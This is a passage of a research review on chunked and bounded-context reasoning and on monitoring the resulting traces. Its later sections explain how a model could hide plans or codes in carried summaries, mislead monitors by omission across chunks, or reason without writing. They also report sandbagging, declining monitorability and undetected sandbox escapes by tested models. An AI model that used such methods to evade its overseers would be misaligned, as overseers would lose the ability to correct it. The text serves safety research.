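In the second column, the four strategies are within 1.2 points of one another, so keeping a log made little difference. These questions also come after the agent has read a long text, in this case the record of another agent's work. But many are about why something happened or how the situation changed, and a summary can preserve that. GrepMem searched its log about 19 times per history and used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone, for a gain of 0.9 points. On ContextBench, it used 19% more tokens than summaries alone and less than a third as many as the MemGPT-style agent.

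The research tasks fall in between. The agent must answer three questions in one session by searching 100,000 documents, and it knows all three from the start. It compacts its context about 26 times on average. Each summary can omit a finding needed for the final answer, so a log should help.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summaries appeared only after training, though. Before training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. Training raised GrepMem by 6 points and lowered the summary version by 7. The best result for summaries, from before training, is therefore less than 2 points below GrepMem's best. Yang and colleagues' confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs, so an unlucky run could account for part of the gap.

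A text search also works only if the agent can guess which words to search for. It can easily find a name or error code it remembers seeing, but a passage that expresses the same idea in different words from the query is harder to find. If nothing in the summary suggests that relevant text exists, the agent may not search at all.

### Does a searchable log still count as constant memory?

With GrepMem, the context stays at 32,768 tokens or fewer however long the agent works, so the KV cache stops growing. The log grows with every message, so total storage grows in proportion to the history's length. In theory, the whole system is no longer limited to problems whose working memory fits in the context.

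At about four bytes per token, the text of a 968,000-token stream takes up about 4 MB on disk, which a computer can search in a fraction of a second. The KV cache for the same stream would take up about 143 GB for Qwen3 8B, the mid-sized model from the first section, or some 36,000 times as much. If only the text is kept, on disk, the amount of processor memory someone has to pay for stays constant.

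The work per answer may increase as the log grows, because a common word will match more lines and the agent may have to read more pages of results or try a narrower search. Everything it reads also takes up context and may bring the next compaction sooner. On ContextBench, GrepMem's accuracy still remained high, even on the longest streams.

An agent can also leave the source text outside the context from the start. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a model uses one tool to read slices of a document and another to start fresh copies of itself on subtasks. Each copy has a context of 8,000 tokens. After training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-5.4 with a million-token context on OOLONG-synth, a long-document benchmark, when the documents were longer than 40,000 tokens. The 8,000-token limit applies to each copy, and the number of copies can grow with the document,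 as in the recursive models of the previous section. The comparison is between a model trained for this kind of work and a general one, so it shows only that small contexts can be enough for these tasks.

### Cutting text without rewriting it

CliffCompaction, from Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, uses no summaries. When a coding agent's context reaches a set size, the harness applies these rules:

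- It keeps the system instructions, the task and the most recent turns in full.
- It cuts each older tool call to its name and main arguments, and each older piece of reasoning to 300 characters.
- It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
- It deletes everything left over from the previous compaction.

The last rule means that text can survive one compaction but never two. If Lₜ is the text the agent has added since compaction t − 1, and cut() applies the rules above, the next context begins with

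Cₜ = cut(Lₜ)

and Cₜ₋₁ disappears completely. A summarising harness would instead summarise Cₜ₋₁ and Lₜ together, so some old information could last indefinitely, but each round could also distort it.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a mostly correct summary can be more dangerous than an obvious gap. An agent may rely on its summary of a file and never check the file itself. If it sees only the command it used to open the file, the gap is obvious and it can run the command again. In their terms, CliffCompaction trades recall (how far back the retained information goes) for precision (how faithful that information is).

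The most controlled comparison uses Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with the same harness and context limits for both methods. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Without compaction, the model solved 59.2%.

| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| 16,000 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| 8,000 | 43.0 | 50.0 |

At 16,000 tokens, the 6-point lead over summaries is several times the variation between runs. The lead of about 2 points over full context is smaller than that variation, so the safer conclusion is that cutting the context to 16,000 tokens did no harm. It also reduced the cost per task from $0.40 to $0.19. At 8,000 tokens, both methods lost a lot of accuracy, and summaries cost $0.60 per task, more than keeping the full context.

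Nguyen and colleagues also tested four methods with a 16,000-token limit on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes real software bugs. With Kimi K2.7, a sliding window, the simplest method, solved 72.8%, CliffCompaction 71.3%, summaries that also cleared old tool results 71.0% and plain summaries 70.3%. These differences are small. The sliding window cost 9% more than full context because the harness sends the model its history as text, so each time the oldest turns drop out, the processor has to recompute the cache for everything after them. Prefix Sliding avoids this by keeping the vectors it has already computed.

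The methods ranked differently on KernelBench, a much longer task in which the agent spent 400 steps trying to speed up code for graphics processors. Its history could exceed a million tokens, but its context was limited to 128,000. With CliffCompaction, the final code ran 3.58 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 3.47 times with summaries and 2.86 times with a sliding window. In a separate run without compaction, the code ran only 1.30 times as fast. That run had a 256,000-token window and a limit of 200 steps, but 98% of attempts filled the window before reaching the step limit, typically after about 99 steps. Compaction helped here mainly by letting the agent continue working.

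A coding agent can lose nearly all of its older history and do no worse, probably because it keeps its work in files, which in effect serve the same purpose as GrepMem's log. The current version of the program is on disk, and so are the documentation and the test results if the agent saved them. Nguyen and colleagues found that tool results and tool calls made up 84% of the tokens in one set of histories, and much of that text is available elsewhere.

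This wouldn't help with records that arrive only once, as in ContextBench. The agent also can't recover a version of a file that it has overwritten, or repeat a tool call after the second compaction has deleted the call. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such cases, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with external memory stores. Their evidence that agents don't need their full history therefore applies to tasks where the environment preserves the important results.

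### When keeping everything fails

These methods are usually judged against full context, which can itself lower accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues list problems with long contexts: irrelevant old text distracts the model, earlier mistakes affect later reasoning, the model falls into repetitive loops, and it overlooks facts in the context. A method that deletes the right text could avoid some of these problems. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this explains why GLM 5.1 solved 54.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks with a 16,000-token limit and 49.8% with full context, although results varied by around 3 points between runs.

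An agent may also act on an old or incomplete version of a fact even though the latest version is in its context, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls state drift. For example, an agent might have a customer's old and new addresses in its context and send the parcel to the old one. Better retrieval doesn't solve this, because the agent already has the right address. The paper found that keeping an explicit record of the current state helped, but turning on a model's reasoning didn't. With reasoning on, accuracy went from 84% to 76% on 50 questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

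Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied a similar failure in ordinary reasoning. In their main test, a model rearranges up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing down the new arrangement after each swap. A simple search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across twelve models, the point at which accuracy fell below half ranged from 19 to 31 swaps.

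If a model had the same chance of a mistake at every step, its success rate would fall exponentially with the number of steps. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster than that, and fitted a formula in which the error rate rises as the reasoning gets longer:

chance of no mistake in d steps ≤ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The numbers are for GPT-4o. At 30 steps the formula gives 35%, close to the measured accuracy, whereas a constant error rate of 2% would give 55%. Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention spreading over more text. They found that attention spread out as accuracy fell, but both change with the length of the reasoning, so this doesn't establish the cause.

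Guo and colleagues cut the context of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and the point at which accuracy fell below half stayed at about 28 swaps. But the model's attempts averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so the smaller context still held nearly all of them in full. The result shows that a model can lose track of a small amount of information with everything in view, but not whether deleting the old arrangements would help.

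Letting the models call an exact solver did help. With it, they correctly answered 76% to 94% of the puzzles longer than 20 swaps, compared with 17% to 42% by reasoning alone. The remaining errors came from calling the solver incorrectly or miscopying its answer.

A direct test of forgetting would show one model only the puzzle and the latest arrangement, then compare its error rate with that of a model that also sees every earlier arrangement. The Sudoku experiments in the previous section come closest to this test. Their summarising model outlasted a full-context model of the same size, but it had learned from exact examples of what to keep.

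## Does a bounded context force a model to put its reasoning into readable text?

A bounded context forces information into text only when the software rebuilds the context from text alone. Even then, people may misread the text, and the model can leave out anything it can work out again from the question. Between resets, the model can reason without writing down its reasoning, just as a full-context model can.

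### The argument and its main gap

The case for expecting readable reasoning goes like this:

1. After a reset, anything the model keeps from its earlier reasoning has to pass through the carried tokens.
2. The carried tokens are text that people can read.
3. So a plan that spans several chunks has to appear in readable text.

*KVMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, explains why nothing else can get through. If C(H) is the text that replaces a history H, two different histories can leave the same text:

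C(H₁) = C(H₂), H₁ ≠ H₂

From then on the model has the same input in both cases, so it can't recover anything that differed between them. *KVMem* presents this loss as a danger because the missing detail may matter later, but it is a safeguard for someone overseeing the model.

Suppose a model is writing a program and detects early on that the tests are too weak to catch a fake solution. In full-context reasoning, the cached vectors from that point stay available, so the model could use them 50,000 tokens later without ever having put the idea into words. A reset that carries over only text deletes those vectors. If that text contains no trace of the idea, the next chunk starts exactly as it would have if the model had never detected the weakness.

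But the model starts the next chunk with the same question and the same weights. If the tests are part of the question, the model may notice the weakness and reach the same idea again. A text bottleneck only restricts what a model can remember, so it gives no protection against a plan that the model can form afresh within a single chunk. It should help more with plans that depend on earlier discoveries or on keeping a story consistent over many chunks.

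### What gets through besides the words

In Delethink, information from deleted text can reach later reasoning only through the carried words, because the software recomputes their vectors after each reset. It could safely reuse the vectors of the question and the 100 opening tokens, because tokens can't attend to later text and all the deleted text comes after these. Resets with a text summary also carry information forward only through the words they keep.

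Other methods keep vectors that the model computed while older text was still visible. The table compares the methods, where W is the size of a sliding window.

| Method | What the model keeps | Form | How far back hidden information can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset with the last tokens (Delethink) | Question, 100 opening tokens, last m tokens | Text | No further than the last reset |
| Reset with a summary | Question and summary | Text | No further than the last reset |
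| Accumulating notes (MEMENTO) | Question and every note | Text and vectors | To the first block |
| Sliding window with a protected question | Question and last W tokens | Text and vectors | W × number of layers in theory, about 1.5 W in practice |
| State-space model (Mamba) | A fixed-size state | Numbers only | To the first token, with fading |
| Full context | Everything | Text and vectors | To the first token |

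MEMENTO never deletes its notes, so the vectors of the first one remain directly available to the end. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed those vectors, accuracy fell by 15 points, which shows that the model uses them. A sliding window has a limited reach, only about 12,000 tokens for a window of 8,192, by the rule of thumb that Muennighoff and colleagues use.

A state-space model is the clearest exception to the argument. It writes ordinary text as it reasons, but it stores its memory of that text as a set of numbers, which it never has to turn back into words.

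Agents can also carry information forward in other places, such as files and searchable logs. These usually contain text, so they don't defeat the argument, but an overseer who reads only the carried summary will miss them.

### How much could each channel hold?

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can convey at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2 bits. A carryover of 4,096 tokens therefore holds at most about 70,500 bits, or 9 KB. The KV cache takes up 28,672 bytes per token, or about 117 MB for the same 4,096 tokens, which is about 13,000 times as much as the text.

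Both figures are upper limits, and actual use is probably far below them because most tokens in ordinary writing are fairly predictable from the ones before. If each token carried only one bit of information, the carryover would hold about 4,000 bits, and the visible working would account for most of them.

The figure for the vectors is even less realistic. The model computes them from the text by a fixed rule, so they can't contain more information than the text does. Even 96,000 tokens of reasoning hold at most 1.65 million bits, less than a five-hundredth of the nominal size of that 117 MB cache. Because the rule is fixed, someone with the model's weights and a saved copy of the full text could also recompute the vectors, apart from small rounding differences. The difficulty is that people can't read them.

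Low capacity alone isn't much protection, though. Choosing one of a thousand prearranged plans takes only 10 bits, so even a short summary has room for a dangerous hidden message. The risk depends on whether the model has learned a code for sending one.

### How much can a model work out without writing?

To make a hidden plan, a model needs hidden thinking as well as hidden memory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much hidden thinking an architecture allows. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next. Each operation combines two numbers or transforms one. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10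 steps.

Finding the smallest possible depth for a network is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion one. The formula for the largest model is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. Cutting the context from 131,072 tokens to 8,192 lowers the bound only to 11,582, or by less than 1%. A bounded context therefore does almost nothing to limit how much a model can compute between two tokens.

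Opaque serial depth also doesn't build up over a long chain of thought, even with full context. Each attention layer uses what the layer below produced for earlier tokens, so hidden information can move forward to later tokens or up to higher layers, but it can return to the bottom layer only through a written token. An ordinary transformer therefore already has to write intermediate tokens during any calculation that needs many more dependent steps than its layers allow.

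A reset from text removes the results of short hidden calculations that would otherwise stay in the cache, but it doesn't introduce the need to think in words.

By the same argument, a model is limited in what it can do with the vectors that MEMENTO and sliding windows keep. It can use a fact from deleted text only at the layer where it stored that fact, or above. In a sliding window, each additional window that information crosses also uses up a layer. After information has crossed 28 windows, a 28-layer model has no layers left to do anything complicated with it. These hidden channels can preserve facts, but they don't allow longer hidden calculations than full context does.

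Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the idea into a standard that developers could apply before they train a model. The result depends heavily on which outputs count as readable, so they set conditions for those outputs. The model must have learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Developers must not add new kinds of output whose meaning comes only from training, or change the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. They also must not train the tokens by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each number would alter the final result.

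The text passed between chunks in Delethink or a summary loop meets these conditions, but the special tokens that some methods train to hold a compressed version of the reasoning don't. The table shows how several designs change opaque serial depth relative to an ordinary transformer.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Compaction into text, or memories stored as text | Unchanged |
| Mamba | Moderately higher |
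| The same layers run k times for each token | k times as high |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors instead of words | 1,000 times as high |
| Stored vectors that the model feeds back in as input | Grows with the longest chain of such memories |

Mamba's position in the table shows that depth and storage are separate. Its state passes from token to token without becoming text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that depth grows in proportion to length for recurrent networks in general, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba's updates are simple enough for a parallel calculation to give the same result in far fewer dependent steps. Mamba can therefore have a long unreadable memory without being able to do much more unwritten reasoning than a transformer.

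What counts as readable can affect the bound on a model's depth more than anything else. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 steps. The bound on its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and roughly 48 times as high if they don't.

A model with low depth can still do unwritten reasoning within a chunk. Developers can train it to do several steps that it used to write out in one pass through its layers, which makes the text less complete without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The company's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is unclear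 why the reasoning became harder to monitor, but such a model could do just as much unwritten reasoning inside an 8,000-token chunk.

### Making text the only route to the answer

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) tested a stricter bottleneck than Delethink's. The model reads a question and writes a short piece of reasoning. The software then removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Delethink keeps the question in every chunk, so a model can ignore its carryover and start again.

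The reward is higher when the reasoning makes the correct answer more probable:

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

Here π is the model in training, and π′ is the original model working from its own reasoning. The main question-answering results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning depending on the task. The comparison model in the table had the same training but could still see the question when it answered. Accuracy is in percent.

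| Task | Before training | Question visible | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU, possibly because MMLU questions contain details and answer options that are hard to fit into 150 tokens.

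The method can encourage a model to write out its intermediate steps, as it did in the addition task. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote out each partial sum, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133, which a reader can check line by line.

To test how much the answers depended on the reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged the text by deleting tokens, changing characters or digits, and cutting off the beginning or end. On average across these kinds of damage, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 25 points more for the model that had only the reasoning than for the one that could also see the question. The difference was 11 points on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K, but on addition the model that could see the question lost slightly more. Some of this difference is expected, because a model that can see the question can still use it when the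 reasoning is damaged. The test shows that the answers depend on the text, but not that the text accurately describes how the model reached them.

A better test for a private code is whether other models can use the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other three. GPT-2 probably couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message, so ordinary language must account for much of the benefit. But reasoning that ends by stating the answer would also pass this test, so the result doesn't rule out a private message alongside the public one.

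Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is enough to produce the answer. The model could still work out an easy answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They consider this unlikely in practice but haven't yet had people study the reasoning directly.

### Will training produce a private shorthand?

A short carryover gives a model an incentive to write densely. In the theoretical analysis in *InftyThink+*, a good summary has to be short enough to fit and informative enough to lead to a correct answer, but it doesn't have to be readable to a person. Sheffield and colleagues say a tighter limit on text could make hidden codes more likely, because the model gains more by packing information into each token. They aren't sure this outweighs the opposing arguments.

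Abbreviated reasoning can still be readable to someone who knows the notation. For example, Kontonis and colleagues told the model that wrote their training notes to use as few tokens as possible, with compact symbols and clauses separated by semicolons. One note about a basketball series defines f as a probability that depends on the number of games and each team's wins, then continues "f(0,0,0)=1; target f(6,3,3)". The worry is that reinforcement learning will go further and produce abbreviations that the trained model can use but people can't interpret.

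Training is less likely to produce a code when the compressed context is text. When a method compresses the context into vectors, backpropagation can adjust every number to help the model use them. Cao and Xie note that this signal isn't available for text. In reinforcement learning, the model samples texts it is already likely to write, and training reinforces the ones that work, so the model would have to write in a code by chance before training could strengthen it.

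Viteri and colleagues also credit a penalty on drifting from the original model's way of writing, with its strength, β, set to 0.1. Delethink's training sets β to 0, and Kontonis and colleagues used 0.001 in their reinforcement learning to keep responses from becoming too short. The values aren't strictly comparable because the rewards differ, but neither of these chunked methods puts much explicit pressure on the model to keep its original style.

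The most relevant evidence from a chunked model comes from *InftyThink+*, whose trained model lost only 2.5 points on AIME 2024 when an outside model wrote its summaries. The outside model wouldn't have used any private code the trained model had developed, so such a code is unlikely to have added more than a few points on this test. The drop may also have nothing to do with codes, because the trained model had learned which facts to keep. Delethink carries over more text between chunks, so its model has less need to abbreviate. Its two published examples show ordinary working, but they are too few to rule out a private code.

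A more direct test would be to have another model paraphrase the carryover at every reset and see whether accuracy falls. Sheffield and colleagues discuss paraphrasing ordinary chains of thought, where doing it often takes a lot of compute because every change to the text invalidates the cache. Chunked methods discard the cache at each reset anyway. Paraphrasing a 1,000-token summary after 6,000 tokens of reasoning would add about 14% to the total text generated, while paraphrasing Delethink's 4,000-token carryover would roughly double it.

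A drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the model was using a code. Sheffield and colleagues cite work in which rewording a model's reasoning moderately reduced its performance, partly because the rewording removed expressions of doubt. A model could also pass the test after reasoning in a code for thousands of tokens within a chunk. It would only need to state its conclusion in plain language before the reset, and the paraphrase would preserve that conclusion. The choice of paraphraser matters too, since a weak one might miss important details and a copy of the model might cooperate by preserving the code.

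### Can clear text still mislead?

A readable carryover can still leave out what an overseer most needs to know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable step in a computation shows its state at that point but doesn't explain the method. A summary might specify an approximation for the next chunk without recording whether the model chose it for its accuracy or because it made the result look better. The deleted reasoning may contain the explanation, if the model wrote it down and the operator saved the text.

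Deliberately misleading text can also mislead the model, because it has to work from the same words as the overseer in the next chunk. If the carryover falsely describes a piece of code as finished, the model will probably treat it as finished from then on. To deceive only the overseer, the model would have to interpret its own words differently from the way people do. Sheffield and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which "good" secretly means "bad", and think a model is unlikely to stumble on such a sophisticated system. Omission is easier because the model can carry over a flawed result without mentioning the flaw, and it doesn't need that information to build on the result in the next chunk.

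Summaries can also mislead by accident. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies agents whose own summaries contain rules unsupported by their earlier work. Just before a reset, the agent writes a summary for its next context, where it is presented as the agent's own earlier work. One version of the prompt tells the agent to include only facts it saw, and to list the rules that apply and any approvals under separate headings, with the exact answer received. The experimenters can replace a sentence in the summary with neutral filler of similar length to isolate its effect. If the agent then acts differently, the sentence was influencing its behaviour, even if it looked like a plain record.

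## How well can a monitor follow a very long chunked trace?

A monitor can check chunked reasoning one chunk at a time, and each check takes the same amount of compute however long the model has been thinking. This works only if someone has saved the chunks that were deleted from the model's context, and it can miss misconduct that shows up only across many chunks. Recent measurements show that the newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, although they still struggle to keep the reasoning that hard tasks require out of their chains of thought.

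### Who can read the reasoning

A monitor is a person or, more often, another language model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags signs of misconduct. It doesn't have to share the agent's context limit. The operator (the company running the agent) can log the text that the software deletes, so it may have the full trace while the agent works from its last 4,000 tokens and the user gets a summary or nothing.

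*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists what three companies showed customers of their models' reasoning in May 2026. Anthropic could return the reasoning in full or as a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left it out by default. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Google displayed the thinking process next to the response in one of its developer consoles.

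The summary that a model carries across a reset is better evidence of what the model is working from than a summary written for customers. The carried summary is all that the model retains of its deleted reasoning. The model doesn't use the customer's summary, so an omission there doesn't affect its work. Customers can save and check the carried summary if the provider returns it as text, but only the provider can check it if it is encrypted.

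Monitoring may be much less effective when monitors read summaries instead of raw reasoning. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, tested how often monitors caught agents secretly completing a side task. Access to the reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. However, monitors caught Claude very often even without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

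In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that developers give qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to raw reasoning. Several developers have already shared such reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman also discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but it wasn't running at the time. Investigators can use a saved trace afterwards, but a monitor can help prevent harm only if it reads the trace in time.

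### Checking one chunk at a time

If the software rebuilds the context from text alone, the model can read only the question, the carryover and the new chunk while writing that chunk. A monitor with these three texts has the same information about the task as the model had. This isn't true of methods that keep cached vectors. In full-context reasoning, a decision at token 900,000 may depend on something at token 20,000, so the monitor needs the whole trace to have the same information.

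The table compares what two monitors would cost if both were GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. One reads each 8,000-token Delethink context once. The other rereads the whole trace every 8,000 tokens, using the cache where it can. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices per million input tokens of $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 for input that the provider also stores in a cache, and $1 for input already in the cache. All three prices double for requests longer than 272,000 tokens. The table's figures leave out the question, the monitor's instructions and its own output.

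| Thinking length | Checking each chunk | Rereading the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| 96,000 | $1.80 | $1.70 |
| 400,000 | $7.90 | $22 |
| 896,000 | $18 | $114 |
| 2,000,000 | $40 | Doesn't fit |

The last trace doesn't fit because Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens. A monitor could also read the 896,000-token trace just once, after the model has finished, for about $18. That would be good enough for an investigation but too late to stop an action.

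Chunks also make it easier to find out why a model did something. An operator can change one sentence of the carryover, run the chunk again and see whether the behaviour changes. Thirty runs with each version would produce at most 240,000 new tokens, wherever the chunk falls in the trace. In full-context reasoning, every rerun of a late passage would also need the cache for everything before it.

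The main drawback of checking so often is false alarms. A million tokens of Delethink reasoning take 249 chunks. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 92% of harmless traces at least once. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless traces, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless chunk in 25,000. An operator would probably use the chunk monitor to decide which traces deserve a closer look.

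Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch real misconduct. If ten chunks each contain evidence that the monitor has a 30% chance of spotting, it will catch at least one instance 97% of the time. But this figure also assumes that the checks are independent, and a monitor that misinterprets the evidence in one chunk may well misinterpret it the same way in the others.

### When each chunk looks harmless

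Suppose an agent is testing whether a drug works. In chunk 3 it runs twelve analyses of the data, which is reasonable for exploration. In chunk 9 it drops eleven of them to save space and carries over the one with the strongest result. In chunk 20 it writes a report that presents this analysis as the only one. A monitor that reads only chunk 20 and its carryover will find that the two match. But the report is badly misleading, because the strongest of twelve results can easily look impressive by chance.

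The model may not have intended to deceive anyone either, because by chunk 20 the other eleven analyses are no longer in its context. A full-context model would still have them, so if it left them out, its reasoning might mention the choice and a monitor could catch it. Resets can therefore spread a fault over several chunks so that no single passage reveals it.

The monitor needs some memory to catch such cases. It could write a 200-token note on each chunk, and a second monitor could read all the notes together. For a million-token trace, the notes would total about 50,000 tokens, which fits easily into the context of a current model. But like a model that summarises its own reasoning, the monitor has to decide in chunk 3 what will matter in chunk 20. It could easily leave "tried twelve analyses" out of its note on a chunk in which nothing went wrong.

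The second monitor would do better if it could search the saved trace, as the agents did when they searched their own logs. When it reads the final report, it could look for every earlier analysis of the same data. Searching works best when the monitor knows what kind of fault to look for. If the trace fits in the monitor's context, it may also be worth having the monitor read the whole trace once at the end.

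### How researchers measure monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. It distinguishes this from faithfulness, which means that the reasoning matches the computation the model performed. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it easily.

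*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates the reasoning text directly for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the output. These ratings are meant as an early warning, and they can't detect reasoning that is clear, complete and false. With chunked reasoning, the rater would need the full log, because the last chunk alone would score badly for coverage even if the model had written down every step.

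Guan and colleagues test whether a monitor gets the right answer, using three kinds of evaluation from OpenAI:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint towards a wrong answer, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the result.
- **Process.** The monitor has to tell how the model solved a problem, such as a question from AIME.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to detect a feature of the result, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

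The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating attempts and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

Noise can make this score misleading. In an intervention test, the model attempts each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, about half the problems will appear to show a positive effect by chance, and the monitor is then penalized for failing to find an effect that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score.

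This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a reinforcement-learning run. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems showed a real effect from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. The model was hardly sandbagging by then, so the apparent fall was noise. Anyone comparing a chunked model with a full-context one could likewise mistake noise for a difference in monitorability if one of them misbehaves less often.

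### Recent models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at reshaping their written reasoning on request. This ability, called controllability, makes it easier for a model to hide things in its reasoning, so the result was reassuring. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on controllability, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast.

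According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, monitors had more trouble with the model's reasoning than with GPT-5.6 Sol's when the test instructions told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't confined to very short reasoning. This was true even for monitors that could see more than the reasoning.

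OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies controllability and how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, treating both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model got better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. All four factors could affect both chunked and full-context models.

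The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar trends in its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives several of the figures:

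- Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models tested was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

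The sandbox figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to take part, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The result shows that an overseer can't rely on watching actions alone if the reasoning becomes uninformative.

Reports of this decline vary by developer. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but also found its reasoning legible and informative. The model's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's after the researchers accounted for reasoning length.

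These findings are moderately encouraging for very long reasoning, because models still have to write down much of what they are doing on a task that needs a hundred chunks of working. But AISI's finding about tens of thousands of words may not apply to chunked models. If a model fails to keep forbidden content out of its reasoning because it gradually loses track of the instruction, resets could help it keep that content out, since each new context puts the question and its instructions only a few thousand tokens away. Resets shouldn't make much difference if the model fails because hard problems require the forbidden content.

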